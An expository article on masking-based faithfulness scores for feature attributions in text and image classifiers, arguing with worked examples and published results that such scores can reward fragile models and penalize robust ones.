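# When an interpretability score rewards fragility and penalizes robustness

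## How explanations are scored by masking what they point to

A feature attribution explains one prediction by a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, a number for how much that part contributed to the output. Researchers often test the explanation by masking, or hiding, the parts with the highest numbers and measuring how much the model's output changes. A large change gives the explanation a better score. Since about 2015, researchers have developed a family of these masking scores for text and image classifiers.

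Researchers built these scores to choose between explanation methods. Many have since used them to choose between models too, treating the higher-scoring model as more interpretable. But a model can score badly simply because its output changes little when words or pixels are removed, and developers often want that stability. Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent conflict between interpretability and robustness comes from the scoring rule.

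### Attributing a prediction to words

Suppose a sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, labels this ten-word film review positive: "Slow to start, but the acting is wonderful and moving." An attribution might give "wonderful" +3, "moving" +2, "slow" −1 and the other seven words 0. According to these scores, "wonderful" and "moving" pushed the output towards "positive", "slow" pushed against it, and the rest made no difference.

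There are many ways to arrive at such numbers. Four come up constantly:

- A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount.
- Integrated gradients add up those rates along a straight line from a blank input to the real one.
- LIME hides random sets of words, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and reads the attributions off its coefficients.
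- A Shapley value is the average change in output when a word joins the review, taken over every order in which the words could join.

Integrated gradients come from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who wanted to repair a defect of plain gradients. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. Their remedy, for feature i of input x with blank baseline x′, is

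IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

and the attributions then sum to f(x) − f(x′), the whole difference between the output on the real input and on the blank one.

Different explanation methods often give different answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Explanations can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. In the paper's example, the model multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients splits the credit evenly if the baseline is (0, 0) and gives all of it to the second feature if the baseline is (1, 0). Anyone choosing between explanations therefore needs a test that does not depend on which one looks nicest.

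### Faithfulness and plausibility

Masking scores are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the explanation that comes with it for the model's actual reasons.

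Checking whether explanations make users better at their jobs doesn't show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. One can instead treat the explanation as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, erase those parts, and see whether the prediction changes.

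In practice, too, a method can score higher than another on plausibility but lower on faithfulness. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and compared several attribution methods on them. On film reviews, attention weights (numbers the network uses to combine information from different words) agreed better with the human markings than LIME did, by 0.417 to 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a masking score defined below, by 0.187 to 0.129. Concluding that attention is plausible and LIME is faithful assumes that the masking score measures faithfulness, and there is no independent answer key to check it against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness tests as an open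 problem, since all of them rely on proxies.

### The formulas

Here, f(x) is the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted, and xₖ is x with its k top-ranked features masked. Masking a pixel usually means overwriting it, and masking a word means deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder.

**AOPC.** The area over the perturbation curve is the average fall in the output as masking proceeds. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced it for images:

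AOPC = [ Σ (f(x) − f(xₖ)) for k = 0 to L ] / (L + 1), averaged over all inputs

They overwrote regions of nine by nine pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant, for L = 100 steps, which covered 15.7% of each image. If the explanation ranks the regions well, the output drops early and the average fall is large.

**Comprehensiveness and sufficiency.** DeYoung and colleagues adapted earlier work on text to score a chosen set of words r, called a rationale:

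Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the rationale hurt the prediction. Sufficiency is confusingly named, since a low score is good and means the rationale alone was nearly enough to support the prediction. To score a full ranking of words, they treated the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn as the rationale and averaged the results.

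These two scores test different claims. Suppose a classifier needs only one of "wonderful" and "moving" to call the review positive, which is called redundancy. The rationale "wonderful" then has excellent sufficiency but almost no comprehensiveness, because "moving" keeps the prediction positive when "wonderful" is removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the two scores can favor opposite explanations of the same output. The paper attributes this to an ambiguity in rationales, which can be read as "the prediction depends on these words" or as "these words are enough".

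**Deletion and Insertion.** Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a pair of scores for images:

Deletion = area under f as the top-ranked pixels are set to zero, from none to all

Insertion = area under f as the top-ranked pixels return to a blurred copy, from none to all

A low Deletion score and a high Insertion score are good. Insertion starts from a blurred image because pixels added to a plain background create sharp edges, and an oval patch can look like a balloon to the classifier. For Deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues write that "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". Blurring would not work for this, because a good classifier fills in small blurred regions from their surroundings.

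If Deletion and AOPC use the same masks over the same range, the Deletion area is roughly the starting probability minus the AOPC. For a given starting probability, a higher AOPC therefore generally means a lower Deletion area.

**Masking fidelity.** Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, use a score that ignores probabilities and waits for the predicted class to change. They replace words with a placeholder, most important first, and count:

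Masking fidelity = 1 − average of (C / N)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, and C is the number masked when the class first changes. If the class never changes, C equals N and the text contributes the worst possible value, however good the explanation was.

Comparing scores between papers requires checking how each one averages them and how much of the input it masks. Samek and colleagues divide AOPC by L + 1 because they count the untouched input as a step. Crothers and colleagues start the sum at the first masked word but still divide by L + 1, which gives the same result because the untouched input adds zero. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, mask all N features and divide by N. For a fully masked text, the first convention gives ten elevenths of the second if the text has ten words and three quarters if it has three, so the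 two don't differ by a constant factor in a dataset of mixed lengths. DeYoung and colleagues have five cuts and divide by six, so a probability that falls from 1 to 0 at the first cut scores 0.83. The amount of masking also varies. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that computed Deletion and Insertion on only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

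Sufficiency has two definitions. DeYoung and colleagues keep a chosen set of words and discard the rest. Edin and colleagues mask words from least to most important and average the drop in the model's output over every step. The definitions are similar because masking the least important words leaves the most important ones. But DeYoung and colleagues test only small retained sets, up to half the text, while Edin and colleagues also include the many steps at which most of the text remains.

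### Two models and one review

The ten-word review shows how these formulas behave when the explanation is faultless. Suppose two simple classifiers each add up the contributions of the words, with "wonderful" at +3, "moving" at +2, "slow" at −1 and the rest at 0. A masked word contributes nothing. Each classifier predicts "positive" if the total is above zero, and converts the total into a probability with the standard logistic curve. The only difference is that Model A starts its sum at 0 and Model B starts at +2, so Model B classifies even an empty review as positive.

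The attribution (+3, +2, −1 and seven zeros) is exactly right for both models. Now mask the words in that order.

Model A starts with a total of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. Masking "wonderful" lowers the total to 1, and also masking "moving" lowers it to −1, which flips the prediction to negative. Flipping it took two of the ten words, so the masking fidelity is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

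Model B begins with a total of 6. The same two masks bring it to 3 and then to 1, which is still positive. The next seven masks change nothing, and masking "slow" at the end raises the total to 2. The prediction never flips, so the formula counts all ten words as masked, and the fidelity is 1 − 1 = 0.

| Score, with the same correct attribution | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Masking fidelity (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
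| AOPC over ten words, divided by 10 (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| The same, divided by 11 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top two words (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Sufficiency, keeping only the top two words (lower is better) | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Sufficiency, masking in increasing order (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Model A scores well ahead in four of the six rows. The other two rows, both versions of sufficiency, barely separate the models and rank them in opposite orders. All of the gaps come from how far each model is from its decision boundary, not from the explanation. When AOPC is computed on the totals instead of the probabilities, both models score 4.7, because every mask changes both totals by the same amount.

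Real networks do more than add up words, and a prediction might survive masking for reasons other than a head start for one class, such as redundancy. Still, the example shows that a perfect explanation can have a fidelity of 0.

### Three kinds of robustness

Of the two models, Model B is more robust to masking. Robustness always refers to a particular kind of change, so Model B may not be more robust to other kinds.

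Most research on the subject concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that the model's output becomes wrong although the right answer stays the same. Crothers and colleagues show a news headline about a "recall vote" in Venezuela, which a classifier correctly labels as world news. When an attacker replaces "vote" with "election", the classifier labels the headline as business news. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers add such altered inputs to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Crothers and colleagues used half original texts and half attacked ones in each training set. A model has adversarial robustness if it keeps giving the correct output under a stated kind of attack.

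For images, robustness usually refers to small changes to the pixels. Samek and colleagues cite earlier work in which a minor change spread over a whole image flips the label, and they distinguish it from their own masking test. Flipping a label with tiny changes requires moving the pixels in a very particular direction. The masking test instead wipes out a few regions entirely, to find those where almost any replacement would destroy the prediction.

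Robustness to word substitution, the second kind, is different again because the text keeps its length and remains readable. Robustness to masking is weak evidence of it. No sequence of masks in the ranked order can flip Model B's prediction, but if an attacker replaces "wonderful" with a synonym that the model scores at −4, the total drops from 6 to −1 and the prediction flips. Conversely, if Model A scores every synonym of "wonderful" at +3, this attack fails, but two masks are still enough to flip its prediction.

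A model has masking robustness, the third kind, if its output stays the same when features are removed. This is the only kind that masking scores measure directly, and it is the hardest of the three to judge as good or bad. Adversarial changes to words or pixels are supposed to preserve the correct answer, but masking may change it. Without "wonderful" and "moving", the rest of the review is arguably negative, so a model that still classifies it as positive is not clearly right. The remaining words are also unlike ordinary training data, which makes the model's response harder to interpret.

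### Comparing explanations and comparing models

Most of the scores began as tools for within-model comparison, which tests several explanation methods on one fixed model. Samek and colleagues compared three ways of making heat-maps on unmodified image classifiers. Petsiuk and colleagues tested their own method, RISE, against others on the image network ResNet50, where it reached a Deletion score of 0.108 and an Insertion score of 0.727. Grad-CAM, an established gradient-based method, reached 0.123 and 0.677. In such comparisons, the model's general response to masking is the same for every method. If one method's ranking makes the probability fall faster than another's, the rankings must differ in some way that affects that model's output.

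Cross-model comparison, which applies one explanation method to several models, appeared almost as early. Samek and colleagues tracked AOPC while a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that it rose and fell with the network's performance. They suggested that AOPC might help to judge networks, at least those with the same architecture, but left this to future research. Petsiuk and colleagues remarked that scores were better for ResNet50 than for the older network VGG16, as one would expect of a better classifier. Their results support this only for Insertion. On Deletion, VGG16 has the better score with all four explanation methods they tried.

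In 2025, Edin and colleagues listed eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC across models, including some on whether adversarial training makes models more interpretable. They consider such comparisons invalid unless AOPC is corrected, and propose rescaling it to the range each model can reach on each input. Crothers and colleagues also object to using masking scores to rank models by interpretability, though they accept them for comparing explanations of a single model.

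In 2017, before most of these studies appeared, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish three sources of a bad result: the artificial inputs that masking creates, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. They argued from axioms instead. Comparing explanations of a single model rules out the model as the cause of a difference in scores. When scores are compared across models, a low score may reflect a poor explanation, a model that does not depend on just a few words, or a model's odd reaction to partly masked text.

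## The case for treating a large drop as a sign of interpretability

A low masking score may only show that a model doesn't depend on a few words. Researchers who rank models by these scores can reply that such a model is harder to explain, so it should score lower.

The argument is that if an explanation names five words, and the model's confidence in its prediction drops sharply when those words are removed, then the prediction depended on them. Removing five irrelevant words would not have caused the drop, unless the model's confidence drops whichever words are removed. Removing random words is an easy way to check for that.

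The argument for using the drop to compare models, and not only explanations, depends on how many words each model uses. Suppose one classifier draws 0.9 of its confidence from a single word, while another draws 0.09 from each of ten words. Even with perfect explanations, masking the top word lowers the first classifier's confidence by 0.9 and the second's by only 0.09. The first is also easier to check, because a person only has to judge whether one word is a good reason for the prediction, whereas an accurate explanation of the second has to mention all ten.

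This argument treats interpretability as something a model has more or less of. Sarpong and Commey do too, defining it as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure, and they keep it separate from attribution. A masking score doesn't measure structure, so using it assumes that reliance on a few words is a good proxy for interpretability in this sense.

Edin and colleagues reject comparisons of raw AOPC between models, though they accept that relying on fewer features could be desirable. They would measure this separately, by the entropy of the attributions, which is low when an explanation gives most of the credit to a few features. But entropy depends only on the explanation, so an explanation that gives all the credit to one irrelevant word has very low entropy, even though masking that word would reveal the mistake.

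### Teaching a classifier to use fewer words

Chen and Ji (2020) state the view most plainly in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They call interpretability an intrinsic property of a network and suggest that two networks with similar architecture and accuracy can differ in it. In their example, two classifiers both label "An exceedingly clever piece of cinema" as positive, but only one has "clever" among its three most important words.

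Their method, VMASK, adds a layer just after the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. For each word in the vocabulary, the layer learns a probability of letting that word through. During training it keeps or blanks out words at random according to those probabilities, and the network learns to maximize

E[log p(y | R, x)] + β · H(R | x)

Here y is the correct label, R is the pattern of kept and blanked words, H is the entropy of that pattern and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is higher when the network predicts well from the kept words. The second is highest when every word has a probability of 0.5, so moving a word away from 0.5 raises the objective only if it improves the predictions. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, the top sentiment words ended up above 0.8 and the most frequent words stayed around 0.5. After training,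 the layer multiplies each embedding by its word's probability, which reduces the weight of unhelpful words without deleting them.

Chen and Ji tested three kinds of network on seven datasets, deleting the five words ranked highest by LIME and, separately, the five ranked highest by a method that estimates Shapley values. AOPC rose in 39 of the 42 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in two. The largest rise, from 35.9 to 46.9 percentage points, came from BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, on short film reviews. Accuracy also rose in all 21 pairings of network and dataset, so concentrating on fewer words did not make the networks less accurate.

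Chen and Ji also have evidence of brevity that doesn't involve a drop. For two of the three kinds of network, the two most important words were enough to reproduce about 80% of the predictions, even on IMDB film reviews averaging 268 words. Guessing would match about half the time, since IMDB has only two classes, but 80% from two words is still a lot. BERT did worse, which they say is probably because it uses more of the context.

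The lists of important words are weaker evidence. Ordinary BERT's top three words for film reviews were "live", "butcher" and "thrilling", and with VMASK they became "powerful", "thrilling" and "outstanding". The second list is more plausible, but if ordinary BERT does rely on "butcher", an explanation that names that word is faithful, and an auditor would want to see it.

### Adversarial training and the gap between BERT and RoBERTa

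Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, used AOPC to ask whether adversarial training makes text classifiers more interpretable. Their training method, A2T, relies on a cheap attack that swaps words:

1. Rank the words by how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in each word's embedding.
2. Going down the ranking, replace words with near-synonyms.
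3. Reject any replacement that changes the part of speech, or that a small language model judges too far from the original meaning.
4. Stop when the classifier gets the text wrong.

Yoo and Qi trained each model for one ordinary pass through the data and three adversarial ones. Before each adversarial pass, they generated new attacked texts equal to 20% of the training set, and they weighted errors on original and attacked texts equally. In a variant called A2T-MLM, BERT proposes replacement words that fit the sentence but need not be synonyms. For comparison, they trained models with two ordinary ways of adding data: SSMBA, which corrupts sentences and reconstructs them, and back-translation, which translates texts into German and back.

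A2T training made the models much harder to fool by word substitution. On IMDB, it cut the A2T attack's success rate from 42.9% to 12.7% for BERT and from 34.3% to 12.4% for RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's basic design and a better pretraining recipe.

To measure interpretability, they drew 1,000 test examples from each of three sentiment datasets: IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. LIME explained each prediction using 1,000 altered copies of the text. They computed AOPC over the top ten words, dividing by eleven. The scores in the table make sense as percentage points.

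| Training | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | BERT, Yelp | RoBERTa, IMDB | RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| A2T | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |
| A2T-MLM | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −1.13 |
| SSMBA | 7.21 | 32.21 | 10.94 | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.43 |
| Back-translation | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −1.06 |

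AOPC rose after A2T training in all six comparisons, and Yoo and Qi concluded that the training can improve interpretability. If they are right, robustness to word swaps and interpretability can improve together. But only BERT on IMDB gained more than one point. Yoo and Qi trained each model three times but reported no spread for these scores, so the smaller gains could be noise.

Not every kind of adversarial training raised AOPC. A2T-MLM also made the models harder to fool, cutting the success of its own attack on BERT from 47.1% to 27.9% on Yelp, but it lowered AOPC in five of the six comparisons and accuracy on all three datasets. Yoo and Qi suspect that its replacements often change what a text means, so that the original label no longer fits. The rise in AOPC therefore seems to depend on the quality of the attacked texts, and more robustness to word swaps doesn't guarantee it.

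In the table, BERT trained with back-translation scores 0.39 on Rotten Tomatoes, while the other four BERT models score between 32 and 35. The 0.39 is very hard to read as a measure of interpretability, since the model also has the highest accuracy of the five, 85.65%. It would be strange if adding translated reviews had made the classifier almost impossible to explain without reducing its accuracy. Yoo and Qi don't discuss the number, and it may be an error.

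The gap between BERT and RoBERTa is far larger than any effect of training. Yoo and Qi write that RoBERTa "might be less interpretable than BERT". On their reading, LIME can point to words that BERT needs but can't do the same for RoBERTa, so a person has less to check. Crothers and colleagues read such gaps as a penalty for robustness. But a gap remained when Edin and colleagues rescaled AOPC to correct for the range of scores that each model can reach. The best explanation method scored 0.75 for a BERT trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the matching RoBERTa.

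Even so, reliance on many words can't easily explain scores as low as RoBERTa's. The Rotten Tomatoes reviews are single sentences of about twenty words, so ten deletions remove around half of a typical review. Ordinary RoBERTa classifies 87.5% of these reviews correctly, but the deletions lowered its confidence by an average of only 0.01 points. A model that relied evenly on the whole sentence should lose some confidence when half of it is deleted. Perhaps LIME ranks RoBERTa's words badly, or RoBERTa responds oddly to sentences with missing words. In either case, the score wouldn't show that RoBERTa relies on too many words for a person to follow.

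### Training for more faithful explanations

Yoo and Qi trained for robustness and measured interpretability afterwards. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), Li, He and colleagues tried to improve both, reasoning that fragile models are one source of unfaithful explanations. Their method, REGEX, has two parts. The first trains the classifier to give stable outputs when its word embeddings change slightly. The second masks the words that integrated gradients rank lowest and trains the model's attention to match the attributions both with and without those words.

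They report comprehensiveness divided by a baseline term, so the score is a rescaled version of the drop. The table shows it before and after REGEX for three of their six datasets. DeepLift and scaled attention are two more attribution methods. DeepLift compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input, and scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

| Order in which words are removed | SST | IMDB | Yelp |
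|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.12 → 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.43 | 0.24 → 0.32 | 0.16 → 0.23 |
| DeepLift | 0.25 → 0.52 | 0.25 → 0.62 | 0.16 → 0.63 |
| Scaled attention | 0.39 → 0.56 | 0.48 → 0.71 | 0.20 → 0.64 |

The first row is good evidence that a large drop is a sign of interpretability. If REGEX had only made the classifiers fragile, removing random words should have hurt them much more than before, but it hurt them barely more. The extra damage came from removing the words that the explanations ranked highly. The pattern is less consistent on three sets of Amazon reviews, where scaled attention improved but plain attention got worse.

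Li and colleagues also removed each part of REGEX in turn. Without the robustness training, comprehensiveness with DeepLift fell from 0.52 to 0.17. Without the part that uses explanations, it fell only to 0.44. Most of REGEX's larger drop when words are removed therefore came from training for stability under small changes. If drops measured only fragility, we would expect that training to make them smaller. However, the training targeted tiny changes to embeddings, and a model can be stable under those while remaining sensitive to missing words.

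Two further tests don't rely on masking. In the first, Li and colleagues trained a new classifier on only the words that an explanation had selected. On Yelp, where DeepLift selected a tenth of each review, the new classifier scored 97.1 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, when the words came from explanations of the REGEX model. It scored 93.6 when they came from explanations of the ordinary model, which itself scored 96.9 with the full text. In the second test, they trained the same model from different random starting points and compared the top quarter of words in the explanations. Across six pairs of models, the average overlap rose from 0.36 with ordinary training to 0.49 with REGEX. Both results fit the claim that REGEX models' reasons are shorter and easier to pin down.

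Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, made the drop itself a training target. Their method learns to combine a language model's attention weights into an explanation. One version adds a penalty when removing the top-ranked words doesn't worsen the prediction enough. With the language model ELECTRA, comprehensiveness on IMDB reached 0.323, against 0.115 for a plain average of the attention weights and 0.139 for LIME. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 0.427, against 0.099 for the plain average. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points on IMDB and 3.7 on SNLI.

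These gains are weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' because the model can achieve them by learning to fail when its top-ranked words are removed. Xie and colleagues also measured simulatability, which is closer to what a person needs. It is how often a second model, trained with the help of the explanations, predicts the first model's outputs. When they trained for several goals at once, the results for each were worse than when they trained for it alone. This suggests that comprehensiveness and predictability are different qualities, though it doesn't show that larger drops make models harder to predict.

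### Small attacks in place of masks

The idea that important features are the ones a prediction can't do without doesn't require masking. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, object that masking builds in a bias. Painting pixels black hardly changes a black dog, so a test that does this will undervalue the dog. They look instead for the smallest attack that changes the predicted class while touching only a chosen set of features S:

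ε(S) = the smallest size of δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with δ = 0 outside S

In this formula, f(x) is the predicted class and δ is the change to the input. An explanation divides the features into those it names and the rest, which gives two measures. A small attack on the named features alone should succeed, so a lower ε is better. An attack on only the remaining features should need to be large to succeed, so a higher ε is better. Finding the exact minimum is intractable for large networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with a standard attack algorithm.

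On handwritten digits, Hsieh and colleagues varied the number of named pixels and took the area under the resulting curve. For attacks on the named pixels, the area was 91.7 when the pixels were selected using gradients and 193.8 when they were selected at random. For attacks on the remaining pixels, the areas were 88.0 and 64.4. Both measures therefore ranked the gradient explanation above the random one. Hsieh and colleagues used the measures only to compare explanations of the same network.

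Across networks, the two measures would move in opposite directions, as Models A and B from the ten-word review show. Model B's head start gives it a total of 6, against 4 for Model A. If each word has an input value of 1 that an attacker can change by any amount, the smallest attack that brings the total T to zero using only the words in S has size T / ‖w_S‖, where ‖w_S‖ is the square root of the sum of those words' squared contributions. For "wonderful" (+3) and "moving" (+2), ‖w_S‖ is √13, or about 3.6. For the other eight words, of which only "slow" (−1) counts, ‖w_S‖ is 1.

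| Smallest successful attack, with the same correct explanation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| On "wonderful" and "moving" only (lower is better) | 1.11 | 1.66 |
| On the other eight words only (higher is better) | 4.00 | 6.00 |

The first measure favours Model A, the fragile one, and the second favours Model B, the robust one, although the explanation is equally correct for both. Making a model harder to attack everywhere worsens its score on the first measure and improves it on the second. Dividing the second number by the first gives 3.6 for both models, because the difference in their overall fragility cancels out. This ratio reflects how much of a model's sensitivity lies in the named words, which is much closer to what the argument from reliance on a few words is about.

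That argument, then, calls for a model that is sensitive to a few features and stable when the others change, rather than a fragile one. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) train image classifiers for that stability. Their method alternates between finding the smallest set of pixels that preserves a prediction and adjusting the model to tolerate the loss of all the others. They then mask the least important pixels first and count stable accuracy as success, so their test favours robustness to that kind of masking.

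Bhalla and colleagues also checked the explanations against a known answer. They added a faint patch of noise to every healthy chest X-ray in a dataset, and the classifier learned to rely on the patch alone. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when they moved the patches to the pneumonia images. After they trained the classifier with their method, the pixels that the explanation ranked highest overlapped with the patch by 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of four gradient-based methods, applied to the original classifier, reached 0.53. Real photographs rarely contain a single known patch to find, and the proof that the approach recovers the right pixels excludes images with redundant evidence.

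## The case that masking scores penalize robust text classifiers

Masking a text's most important words until the predicted class changes is also a way of attacking a classifier. An attacker tries to change the output with as few edits as possible, and masking fidelity is highest when very few edits are enough. If the edits don't change the correct answer, a model that changes its answer early makes a mistake early and receives a higher score for it.

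Because of this resemblance, Crothers and colleagues object to ranking models by masking scores. They would rather call the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking", a name that doesn't imply that more is better.

### When masking counts as an attack

In their example, a BERT classifier changes its label for a headline about the Venezuelan recall vote from world news to business news when an attacker replaces "vote" with "election". Masking "vote" causes the same change, and integrated gradients rank it as the most important word.

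A person would still file the headline under world news with "vote" masked, since it also mentions Chavez, rival supporters, possible fraud and the government. The classifier was therefore wrong to change the class. But masking just one of the headline's 24 words changed it, which gives a masking fidelity of about 0.96 if we count words instead of tokens. A more robust classifier that kept the right answer would have scored lower.

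This holds only when masking leaves the true class unchanged, and in the ten-word review masking arguably changed it. That depends on the task, so Crothers and colleagues advise researchers to consider the dataset before judging whether a large response to masking is good or bad.

Attacks designed to fool a classifier often change the true class too. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) collected 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers and showed each of 5,581 altered texts to five crowd workers. The original label still fitted about 81% of the altered toxic comments, but only about half of the altered film reviews and climate tweets. One attack turned "the acting is amateurish" into "the acting is enthusiastic", and a classifier that then answers "positive" is correct. Masking is therefore no worse in this respect than some standard attacks, but in both cases a changed prediction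 is an error only if the right answer stayed the same.

### A review that never turns negative

In a second example, Crothers and colleagues took a fragment of a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", and masked its words in the order given by integrated gradients.

| Newly masked word | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| "beautiful" | 97.6% |
| "images" | 96.4% |
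| "solemn" | 71.7% |
| "The" | 86.0% |
| "and" | 94.8% |

The explanation looks good because its top three words are the ones a person would pick, and the classifier is least confident when all three are removed. But the prediction never changes, so the fragment contributes a fidelity of 0.

Scores that mask a fixed number of words also have trouble with this fragment. Comprehensiveness is 0.27 for the top three words but 0.04 for the top five, because the probability rises again as more words are masked. Deleting the words instead of masking them has the same problem, since the classifier gives the single word "words" a 94.6% chance of being positive. Like Model B, which starts at +2, this classifier leans positive when it has little input.

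Unlike the headline, the fragment doesn't show a classifier resisting an attack. "Words" on its own is neither positive nor negative, so 94.6% is hardly a sign of good judgement. Crothers and colleagues turn to toxic comments for an example of a low score that may reflect something good about the model.

### BERT and RoBERTa on toxic comments

They took eight ready-made classifiers from Asthana and colleagues' benchmark, one BERT and one RoBERTa for each of four datasets: film reviews, tweets about climate change, comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and comments from news sites (Civil Comments). The classifiers for the last two datasets detect toxic comments. They computed the explanations using integrated gradients, with a blank embedding as the baseline and 30 steps along the path. The fidelity scores come from 1,600 texts, 200 for each classifier.

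The macro F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. All figures are percentages.

| | Film reviews | Climate tweets | Wikipedia | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, BERT | 91.0 | 65.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 |
| Macro F1, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 74.6 | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| Masking fidelity, BERT | 49.1 | 67.8 | 30.4 | 10.3 |
| Masking fidelity, RoBERTa | 45.5 | 72.2 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
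| Texts that never flipped, BERT | 35.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 88.0 |
| Texts that never flipped, RoBERTa | 35.5 | 14.0 | 86.0 | 94.0 |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers perform the task almost equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. The last two rows explain most of the gap. BERT changed its prediction at some point during masking on 91% of the comments, and RoBERTa did so on only 14%.

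About 91% of the comments in this dataset are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment will rarely make it toxic. Crothers and colleagues therefore argue that RoBERTa's low score is "arguably" a good sign, because it suggests that the model resists an attack meant to make it classify harmless comments as toxic.

A short calculation makes their point stronger. If a perfect classifier never called a harmless comment toxic, however many words were masked, every harmless comment would contribute 0 to its fidelity. Even if every toxic comment flipped at the first mask, the classifier's fidelity could not exceed about 9%, the share of toxic comments. BERT's 30.4 is more than three times that limit. If the 200 sampled comments had the same mix as the full dataset, BERT can only have scored that high by calling harmless comments toxic once enough of their words were masked.

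The same figures also show that BERT's flips came much later than RoBERTa's. Comments that never flip add nothing to the average fidelity, so dividing it by the share that did flip gives the average for those alone. For BERT this is 30.4 / 0.91, or about 33%, so a flip required masking an average of 67% of the tokens. For RoBERTa it is 11.8 / 0.14, or about 84%, so a flip required masking only 16% on average.

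A likely explanation is that the two classifiers assign opposite labels when most of a text is missing. If BERT treats a string of placeholders as toxic, nearly all harmless comments will eventually flip and toxic ones won't. The 9% of comments that never flipped would then be the toxic ones, which is consistent with the share of toxic comments in the data. If RoBERTa treats placeholders as harmless, only toxic comments will flip, as soon as the mask covers the insult. Crothers and colleagues don't split their results by class, so this remains a guess. They do report that masking changed RoBERTa's internal representations of these comments less than BERT's.

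Across all six datasets and twelve attack methods in the benchmark, Asthana and colleagues found that 66% of attacks on RoBERTa succeeded, compared with 63% on BERT, so it would be wrong to conclude that RoBERTa is harder to attack in general. Their attacks on toxicity classifiers all began with toxic comments that the classifier had caught, because people usually want to get abuse past a filter and seldom want a harmless comment blocked. On Civil Comments, both classifiers hardly ever flipped under masking, but they are stable mainly on harmless comments. One attack that misspells words succeeded 99% of the time on that dataset.

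The other two datasets show no general advantage for BERT. With 200 texts, the standard error of a fidelity score can be as large as 3.5 points, so the gap on film reviews (49.1 to 45.5) could easily be chance. On climate tweets, RoBERTa has the higher score. These results count against Yoo and Qi's suggestion that RoBERTa is inherently less interpretable, at least as far as masking fidelity can test it.

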